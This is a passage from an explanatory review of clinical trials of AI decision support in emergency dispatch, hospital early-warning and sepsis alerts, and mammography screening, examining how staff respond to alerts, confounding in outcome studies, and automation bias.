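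Dispatchers did so well in the control group because the trial could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and these seem to have been easier to recognise. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%. If the dispatchers' errors had been unrelated to the software's, dispatchers would also have recognised about 77.5% of the flagged arrests, but in the control group they recognised 90.5%. The trial excluded some kinds of call, so the dispatchers' two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same arrests.

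The Danish software and human dispatchers both rely on what the caller says, so it would not be surprising if they missed some of the same cardiac arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a later study of the software's errors. The arrests the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier, all of which also mislead dispatchers.

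To learn how much a model could help, a hospital or call centre should therefore count the emergencies that the model flags and the staff miss. The difference between their sensitivities doesn't give this number. If the staff and the model each recognise 80% of arrests, the model could catch anywhere from none to all of the arrests that the staff miss, depending on how many of the same ones it also misses.

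### Why didn't the alerts help more?

In most of the flagged arrests, the dispatcher would have recognised the problem anyway, so an alert could only have saved time. It came about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, early enough to be useful. But dispatchers who saw the alert took 20 seconds from that point to recognise the arrest, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. Perhaps the dispatchers who saw it were already asking about the patient's breathing and wanted to hear the answer before deciding it was a cardiac arrest.

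At the control group's rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They missed 22, even though a correct alert was on the screen each time. The alerts may therefore have helped dispatchers recognize about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, although the data are compatible with anything from none to about 70%.

False alerts could have made dispatchers distrust the system, since 82% of the alerts they saw were wrong. Alert fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the 2,581 alerts shown over 16 months amount to about five a day for the whole call centre, far fewer than many hospital wards receive from a sepsis model. The trial didn't ask dispatchers why they ignored an alert, so this is a guess.

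Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised. By the cost formula, obeying every alert would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending one unnecessary response. Many people would accept that ratio, though an unnecessary response may occupy a doctor-staffed vehicle that is needed elsewhere.

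Dispatchers were also not required to act on an alert, even by asking again whether the patient was breathing. The trial did not require any group to respond, so it can't show whether such a requirement would have helped. The researchers regret not giving dispatchers more training. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and applied the lessons to calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

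### What call centres have tried since

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. Eleven developed models on past records, and none of those had independent external validation. In one of the eleven, the model classified calls correctly more often than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) but undertriaged slightly more (8.1% against 6.7%). Newer work with large language models has used simulated calls and scenarios. For example, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, but this is little evidence of how it would affect a real dispatcher.

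The second randomised trial took place in two Swedish regions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In the intervention group, the software marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient should get the ambulance first.

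Dispatchers who saw the mark chose the patient the software had picked 80.9% of the time, while those who did not see it chose the same patient 54.0% of the time. The prediction therefore changed many decisions, unlike in Copenhagen.

The improvement in those decisions was much smaller. The researchers judged each choice by the vital signs that the ambulance crew later measured. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have done so in 55.7%. If dispatchers had always followed the software, the figure would have been 72.2%.

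The evidence for even this small gain is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make the result statistically insignificant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the comparison when the computer put them in the control group. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

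The Swedish dispatchers may have taken more notice of the software because they had asked for the comparison when they had to choose, and their own information was barely better than chance. Following the software also did not require an extra ambulance, since one was going to one of the patients anyway. A Copenhagen dispatcher who accepted an alert had to commit an ambulance and a doctor, usually for a false alarm. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other.

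The software marked a patient in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was lower. The marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange cases, but dispatchers followed the software almost equally often in both.

### A mortality score in Maastricht

The Dutch trial, MARS-ED, tested RISKINDEX, a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. It uses age, sex and the results of at least four routine laboratory tests from the first two hours in the emergency department. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score had achieved AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 in three other hospitals.

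The trial randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients seen by internal medicine specialists at Maastricht's university hospital to care with or without the score. In both groups, the physician first examined the patient and made a plan. A researcher then asked the physician to rate, from 1 to 10, how worried they were and how ill the patient seemed. The researcher also asked, "Would you be surprised if this patient dies within the next 31 days?" In the intervention group, the researcher then showed the physician the score and the average risk for patients of the same age and sex, and asked whether the physician wanted to change the plan.

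The results appeared in December 2025, according to Maastricht University. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) gives these figures for predicting death:

| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RISKINDEX | 0.84 |
| Physician's rating of how ill the patient was | 0.76 |
| Physician's level of concern | 0.74 |
| Physician's answer to the surprise question | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, because finer scales tend to raise the AUROC. The physicians answered yes or no, or rated patients from 1 to 10, while the risk score runs from 0 to 100. Even so, the risk score also did better than several established scores, which reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

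Physicians changed the plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. The researchers had based their sample size on a difference of two in 100, or about 13 of these patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups.

The score was higher than the physicians expected for 26.6% of patients, or about 170 people, and lower than expected for 24.6%. The physicians still kept their plan in nearly all of these cases.

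One reason may be that a risk score doesn't show what a physician should do differently, even if it predicts death more accurately than the physician does. A 92-year-old with advanced cancer may have a high score that no treatment can lower. A patient with severe pneumonia may also have a high score, but the physician has probably already ordered antibiotics and a bed. Physicians admitted 62.5% of the patients in the trial, so many of those at high risk were probably staying in hospital anyway. The physicians could also see the laboratory results used to calculate the score.

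### What it means to show the score last

The score also had little chance to influence the physicians because they saw it only after reaching a conclusion. By then, they may have explained the plan to the patient, and changing it would have meant reopening the decision in a busy department.

But the same order protected the physicians' independent judgement. A score based on age, sex and blood tests doesn't account for how a patient looks or breathes. Someone with early meningitis might have fairly normal results and a low score. Automation bias might lead a physician who saw that score first to examine the patient less carefully, whereas one who had already noticed a stiff neck would be less likely to dismiss it.

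Two people, or a person and a model, can catch each other's errors if they judge independently. If a physician and a model each miss 20% of emergencies and their errors are unrelated, only 4% will be missed by both. If the physician always adopts the model's answer, both miss the same 20%. In practice their errors overlap, as in Copenhagen, so the advantage is smaller. It also depends on the physician reconsidering when the model disagrees, and in Maastricht physicians almost never changed their plans.

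Asking the physicians for their ratings first also made the accuracy comparison possible. If they had seen the score beforehand, as triage nurses see TriageGO's advice, their ratings would have partly reflected it and would not have shown how well they judged patients alone.

MARS-ED can't show how much the timing of the score contributed to its lack of influence, because no group of physicians saw the score first. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning patients to three groups, with the physician seeing the score before the examination, after making a plan, or not at all. Researchers would have to count both the plans that the score improved and the correct plans that it made worse.

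A hospital could also keep the physician's first judgement but require a second look when the score is much higher than the physician expected. Physicians in Maastricht would have had to reconsider about a quarter of their patients if every higher-than-expected score had required a second look. Requiring a larger gap would take less time but could miss some patients who would benefit from a second look.

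### Accuracy, decisions and benefit to patients

A model's accuracy, its users' accuracy and its benefit to patients each need a separate study. Tests on old recordings showed that the Copenhagen software was more sensitive than dispatchers, but it took a trial to show that dispatchers who received its alerts did little better than those who didn't. Neither result could establish whether more patients survived.

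The trials provide very little evidence on that last question. In Copenhagen, patients' hearts started beating again in 31.8% of cases with alerts and 28.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Maastricht, 45 patients died in each group, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. The Swedish trial measured how sick patients were when the ambulance reached them but did not test whether reaching the sickest first improved their outcomes.

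A model's effect on survival is hard to measure because the model can help only some patients. As an invented example, suppose alerts led dispatchers to recognise five more of every 100 arrests, and recognition raised those patients' chance of survival by ten percentage points. Overall survival would rise by only half a point, say from 10% to 10.5%. A trial would need about 58,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this rise, and recruiting them all in Copenhagen would take more than a century.

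Many cities would therefore have to take part, and few would want to until a smaller trial had shown that the software improves staff decisions. If staff make the same decisions with a model as without it, there is little reason to expect their patients to do better.

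## Early-warning alerts with an assigned responder

In the Copenhagen and Maastricht trials, staff saw the software's output but did not have to act on it. Some hospitals assign specific people to respond to early-warning alerts. In a randomised trial in Cleveland, an emergency department notified pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients received antibiotics a little under an hour sooner, even though the alerts came from the first Epic Sepsis Model. But a responder can help only the patients the model flags. In a study of Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California, about half of the ward patients who died in hospital had never reached the alert threshold.

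### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor calculates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. Under the cost formula, this threshold corresponds to counting a miss as 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49% for the model.

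Ward staff don't see the score. The alert goes to a specially trained nurse at another site, who reads the patient's chart and calls the hospital's rapid-response nurse. The rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients, does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.

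The remote nurse then keeps checking the chart to confirm that hospital staff have done what the programme requires, and so should notice if nobody acts on an alert. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, report that remote nurses work around the clock and that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year. In two pilot hospitals, clinicians had seen the scores on their own screens. When Kaiser expanded the programme, it removed these displays and routed alerts through the remote nurses, partly to limit alert fatigue.

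Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 more hospitals, a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 that would have triggered an alert but the programme was not yet running. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for about every 26 patients flagged.

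The researchers could not show how the programme saved lives. They found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes to patients' care directives. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that is a different benefit from surviving. The first three hospitals started in random order, but Kaiser chose the order of the others for practical reasons. The researchers accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result.

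Kaiser's result is better than most, and other evidence suggests that a responder alone may not be enough. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial in which alerts to a rapid-response team shortened patients' stays but did not change intensive care admissions or deaths in hospital. They also cite a hospital that showed an automated score directly to ward nurses, who largely ignored it. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, found that response systems built around such scores produced at best small and inconsistent reductions in unexpected deaths and cardiac arrests.

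Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina use a similar arrangement for sepsis, called Sepsis Watch. A rapid-response nurse monitors emergency patients' scores and phones the doctor about patients at high risk. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke model predicted sepsis a median of five hours ahead in an early test. A multisite validation followed in 2025. Such a study can show whether a model's predictions remain accurate in other hospitals, but not whether those hospitals have a nurse free to make the calls.

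Duke has since added a model for general deterioration on step-down units, which care for patients who need more monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. It went live in May 2025 after a year of prospective validation, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

### Confirm, dismiss or pause

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends sepsis alerts directly to the staff treating the patient. An icon appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record without interrupting anyone's work. A nurse can enter an assessment and pass the case on, but the system prompts a doctor or another clinician who can prescribe to make the decision. That clinician can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available, and can order treatment from the same screen.

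The system prompts staff to respond but can't make them, and no remote nurse calls if nobody opens the icon. The TREWS team reviewed weekly summaries of each unit's responses. These could show that staff on a unit were neglecting alerts, but usually too late to help the patients concerned.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS sepsis alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Users of most such systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital provides dedicated staff. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

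Part of the reason may be that the alerts were easy to check. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, the system alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, because clinicians had asked for something they could verify. This shortens the warning time, but a later alert that a doctor believes may do more good than an earlier one dismissed for lack of symptoms.

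### What the 3.3 percentage points compare

Roy Adams and colleagues examined whether patients did better when clinicians responded promptly to TREWS alerts. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis who were flagged before anyone started antibiotics, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022). After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

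*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, presents this as a reduction that clinicians achieved by acting on the alerts. The TREWS study's design can't establish that. TREWS monitored all the patients, so the study compares two kinds of response to an alert, and the slower group includes patients whose alerts doctors had dismissed. Septic patients whose doctors recognise the illness would probably do better than those whose doctors don't, even without the alerts.

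Prompt confirmation may also be a mark of easier cases. In this invented example, confirming an alert has no effect on survival, but doctors more often confirm alerts for patients with typical signs of sepsis, who are also less likely to die:

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with typical signs (10% die) | 350 | 150 |
| Patients with unclear signs (20% die) | 200 | 300 |
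| Deaths | 75 | 75 |
| Mortality | 13.6% | 16.7% |

The gap is about three percentage points, close to the one Adams and colleagues reported. Their adjustment should have removed recorded differences in age, illness and severity, but it could not remove differences that a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

Data from the Johns Hopkins hospitals suggest that such differences existed. Doctors who evaluated an alert on a septic patient were more likely to dismiss it if the patient lacked key symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight, and were slower to evaluate alerts on units that had received many in the previous day. A well-staffed ward that answers alerts quickly may also give fluids on time, watch patients closely and call for help sooner, any of which could save lives without the alert. But patients over 70,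 who are more likely to die of sepsis, were more likely to get a prompt evaluation, and this difference may have led the study to understate the benefit.

Earlier antibiotics could explain some of the gap. Al-Juhani and colleagues report that patients received them about 1.8 hours sooner when staff promptly addressed the alert. But doctors who had already decided that a patient was septic would both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, so this result has the same weakness. A trial that hid alerts for randomly selected patients would give a much clearer answer. Johns Hopkins and some of the developers also earn money from licensing the technology to Bayesian Health, which sells it.

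### A weak model in Cleveland

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial of the first Epic model. From August to December 2019, MetroHealth randomly assigned adults in its main emergency department to standard sepsis care with or without alerts. Each alert placed a flag in the patient's electronic record and notified a pharmacist. The trial covered nearly 600 patients, according to Case Western Reserve University.

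Yasir Tarabichi says in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that patients in the alert group received antibiotics a little under an hour sooner. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* quotes the researchers as finding no increase in undesirable or potentially harmful treatment. This matters because a model with many false alarms could easily have led to unnecessary antibiotics.

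The gain in antibiotic timing is more convincing than the extra 1.6 days. One estimate cited earlier links each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If 15% of patients would otherwise die, treating everyone an hour sooner would save about 0.6 lives per 100 patients. Even if each patient saved gained all 28 days, the average gain would be less than 0.2 days per patient. The trial reported medians, which can change differently from averages, but 1.6 days is much more than faster antibiotics alone should produce. The pharmacists may have improved care in other ways, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

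The model missed two thirds of septic patients at Michigan but was useful in Cleveland. It may have been more accurate there, since its performance varied widely between hospitals.

The pharmacist probably matters too. As at Michigan, many of the correct alerts may have come after a doctor already suspected sepsis. But the pharmacist hasn't examined the patient and may not know of the doctor's suspicion until the alert arrives. The pharmacist can then ask whether the doctor wants antibiotics, suggest a drug and have it ready. So an alert that comes too late to be useful as a prediction can still shorten the time between the doctor's suspicion and the first dose. ContagionLive reports that pharmacists valued the system most and felt more connected to the doctors' decisions.

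The response rate can also matter more than the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have untreated sepsis. A weak model that flags 33 of them leads to treatment for about 30 if staff respond to nine in ten alerts. A better model that flags 60 leads to treatment for only 24 if staff respond to four in ten. If staff responded to nine in ten of the better model's alerts, 54 patients would be treated. A high response rate doesn't help the 67 patients whom the weak model never flagged.

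The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Both groups were also treated in the same department, which may have affected the difference between them. It would have narrowed if doctors became more alert to sepsis in all patients, or widened if staff attended to flagged patients ahead of the comparison group.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In another emergency department, the Epic model made little difference to how quickly more than 200 septic patients received antibiotics, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Al-Juhani and colleagues report that in a randomised trial of a different model in Thailand, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage with alerts, compared with 60% without them.

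### Nurses' charting as a sign of worry

The largest randomised trial of these systems tested CONCERN, which did not assign a specific person to respond. CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from how nurses use the electronic record. Nurses often notice small changes, such as a paler face or slower recovery after turning over in bed, before the vital signs become alarming. They note concerns throughout the record, but colleagues rarely look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

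The model therefore tracks care beyond the routine. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the examples of a nurse checking a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six, and a nurse holding back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. Every hour the model updates a green, yellow or red icon in the patient lists of all the nurses and prescribing clinicians on the unit. They can click it for an explanation, but no one has to record a response. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

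In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to show the icon or continue as usual. The trial ran for a year in each system and included 60,893 hospital stays. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 of 27,869 without it (0.95%). The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch puts the number needed to treat at 250, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

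In the CONCERN trial, unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which may mean that staff moved patients earlier, while there was still time to help them. But at Kaiser, intensive care admissions fell among flagged patients. Kaiser's physicians could also respond with a palliative care consultation, which may lead some patients to decline intensive care. The CONCERN trial, however, excluded patients who already had palliative care or an order not to resuscitate. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, suggests that hospitals expand intensive care before adopting the system.

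The additional transfers also complicate the count of deaths. In the Rossetti and colleagues preprint, the survival analysis stopped at a patient's first serious event. If a patient's icon turned red and he moved to intensive care and died there three days later, the analysis would count an unexpected transfer but not a death. If he had died on a usual-care ward before a transfer, it would count the death. Some of the fall in deaths could therefore come from leaving out patients who died after a transfer. Comparing all deaths in hospital, regardless of earlier events, would avoid this problem.

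The difference between 0.55% and 0.95% may also partly reflect which units were in each group. The usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine, so more deaths would be expected in usual care even if the icon did nothing. The adjusted result accounts for time in intensive care, but the number needed to treat is calculated from the unadjusted percentages. Lead author Sarah Rossetti disclosed in a 2026 talk, *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, that she is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

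Even with these reservations, the trial is evidence that an alert can help even when no one person is required to answer it. CONCERN may work because it shows the doctor that a nurse is worried, and the doctor can then ask the nurse why. An alert based on blood tests alone doesn't direct the doctor to a colleague who already knows why the patient seems unwell.

### The cost of having someone ready

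Kaiser's 21 hospitals answer 16,000 alerts a year, or about two per hospital per day. Most of the staff time goes to keeping someone available. Keeping one rapid-response nurse on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year per hospital, or about 184,000 hours across the 21. That is 11 or 12 hours of cover for each alert, not counting the remote nurses and the physicians.

Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme avoided three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. With 153,000 hospitalisations a year, that is about 460 deaths avoided annually, although the paper gives 520. Using the lower figure, each death avoided took about 400 hours of rapid-response cover. Many people would consider that worthwhile, and the nurses can attend other emergencies between alerts. A hospital that already has a rapid-response team would need to add much less cover. But Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote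 nurses over 21 hospitals, and the researchers warn that many others may be unable to afford this.

TREWS needs no separate team, but it takes time from the doctors and nurses already treating patients. At a confirmation rate of 38%, clinicians evaluate between two and three alerts for each case of sepsis they confirm. If Cleveland's alerts had had Michigan's positive predictive value of 12%, its doctors and pharmacists would have considered about eight patients for each one with sepsis.

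A hospital can limit the responder's workload by sending alerts only about the sickest patients. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey notifies its rapid-response teams when a patient enters the highest-risk category, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. Patients just below that category then depend on the ward's ordinary care.

### Patients who never trigger an alert

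Every hour that a nurse spends on flagged patients is an hour away from others, and staff may watch a patient less closely if they expect software to warn them. Escobar and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in 504,889 hospitalisations in which the patient never reached the threshold. The death counts below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages:

| | Reached the threshold | Never reached it |
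|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 43,949 | 504,889 |
| Deaths in hospital | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Change in 30-day mortality with the programme | −16% (−22% to −10%) | −3% (−7% to +2%) |
| Change in intensive care admissions | −9% (−16% to −2%) | −6% (−11% to −1%) |

There is no sign that unflagged patients fared worse overall. The upper end of the interval is a 2% rise in mortality, which would mean less than one extra death per 1,000 unflagged patients. These patients left hospital very slightly later once the programme was running. Staff may have given them less attention, but the delay could have many other causes.

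This group also helps to test whether the programme itself saved lives. If Kaiser's hospitals had improved overall, mortality should have fallen by a similar proportion in both groups. It fell clearly only among patients whose alerts brought a nurse to the bedside. However, intensive care admissions fell by nearly as much in the unflagged group, so something other than the alerts probably reduced those. A cultural change that mainly affected care for the sickest patients could also have produced the mortality pattern.

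The 5,600 deaths among unflagged patients show how much the programme leaves to ordinary care. Some of these patients were probably dying of illnesses that no treatment could reverse, and others may have collapsed too suddenly for a 12-hour warning. But the model's sensitivity is 49%, so it also misses many patients whose decline a nurse or doctor might notice.

Stable mortality doesn't prove that staff watched these patients as closely as before. Nurses might have checked them less often without causing enough harm to change the death rate. Kaiser's design offers some protection because ward nurses can't see a low score and be reassured by it. But they may still learn to treat the absence of a call as a sign that a patient is doing well.

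TREWS carries a more direct risk for the 18% of septic patients it misses. Emergency staff told Henry and colleagues that they used its alerts to help decide whom to see next. In a full department, seeing a flagged patient sooner means someone else waits longer, and that person may have sepsis the model has missed. One clinician had seen colleagues rely on tools and "stop assessing" patients, and another said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". These interviews took place at one hospital and can't show how often either problem occurs.

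COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, labels cases indeterminate when they are too uncertain to classify, instead of raising an alert, according to Al-Juhani and colleagues. This reduces false alarms, but indeterminate patients get no more attention than those rated low-risk unless the hospital assigns someone to check them. A 2024 evaluation linked the introduction of COMPOSER with fewer sepsis deaths, but it compared patients treated before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed.

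CONCERN's green icon explicitly marks a patient as low risk. If a nurse responds by checking the patient less often, the model has fewer extra observations to detect and the icon is more likely to stay green. A rushed shift could have the same effect, because the model may not distinguish a worried nurse who has no time to record extra observations from one who isn't worried. The developers anticipated that charting might change and planned to update the model every three months if necessary. According to Rossetti, they decided to keep the same version throughout based on a check of its performance at the first site.

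The CONCERN trial randomised whole units and counted deaths among patients with every colour of icon, so any harm to patients with green icons would have reduced the overall benefit it measured. But a larger benefit to other patients could still have hidden a small harm to this group. Electronic records show when nurses take vital signs, so hospitals could look for such harm directly by comparing how often nurses check unflagged patients on units with and without alerts. This would reveal any drop in surveillance sooner than death rates would.

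## Breast screening, colonoscopy and the findings that software misses

Hospitals seldom learn whether staff would have caught the emergencies that a model missed, because nobody re-examines every patient without an alert. This is easier to test in breast screening, because mammograms (X-rays of the breast) stay on file, a radiologist can read every one regardless of the software's score, and many missed cancers are found within a few years. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists supported by software missed no more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But in a British experiment, the software made mammogram readers much worse at finding the cancers it had failed to mark.

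### One reader or two

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany the two read independently, and a consensus conference may then settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Each reader can catch some cancers that the other misses, but radiologists are scarce and most of the mammograms are normal.

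The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to have fewer scans read by a second radiologist. Software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis:

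| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, so roughly 12 scans in 100 had a second reader.

### Why count interval cancers?

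An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the group screened with software and 93 in the other. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so they include many of the most serious misses.

The count of cancers diagnosed after a normal mammogram is fair because these cancers come to light whether or not the software or the radiologist suspected anything. Treatment doesn't distort the count as it does with sepsis alerts, because women with a normal result aren't treated.

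Counting interval cancers still doesn't give an exact number of misses, because some of these cancers grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at the screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, therefore had two radiologists review the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and separate the missed cancers from those that showed minimal signs or none. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that one radiologist misses and a colleague finds at the next screening.

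Longer follow-up picks up more missed cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the software's was 54.1%. Much of the gap between these figures and MASAI's probably comes from the longer follow-up and from counting one reader instead of two.

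MASAI's result also looks stronger when judged by sensitivity than by interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. If the 76 extra cancers would all have caused symptoms before the next screening, the software group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. So most of the extra cancers probably could have waited until the next screening, or might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

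The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval falls below that limit. Using the software saved a great deal of work without missing many more dangerous cancers, and it may have missed fewer.

### Cancers with low scores

MASAI tested the software and radiologists together, so its main results don't show how often a lone radiologist found a cancer that the software had scored low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports how the software version used in MASAI scored mammograms from Norwegian women whose outcomes were already known. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval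 cancers. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers.

A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. The update therefore made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they had missed. Dispatchers and software in Copenhagen also seemed to miss many of the same cardiac arrests.

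A high score is of limited use if the software marks the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy markers in the breast. The software gave ten of the cancers an intermediate or elevated score but marked the actual cancer in only three.

Sorting scans by score also changes what each radiologist expects to see. If MASAI's scores were distributed as in Norway, screening detected cancer in about one in 20 scans with the top score and about one in 1,000 of the rest. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that readers may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when the share of cancers in their reading list changes. A radiologist who reads hundreds of low-scoring scans might well become less likely to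 flag one.

Software may also raise no concern because it never received the scan. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, a coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29%, from reaching the software, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The software's own rules excluded another 1,260. Where the software did read the scans, it helped find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. But a hospital that uses such software needs its displays to distinguish "low risk" from "not assessed".

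### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. It can lead a radiologist to adopt a wrong rating that the software suggests, or to overlook a cancer because the software has marked nothing.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when the software's rating is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in this table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

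| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

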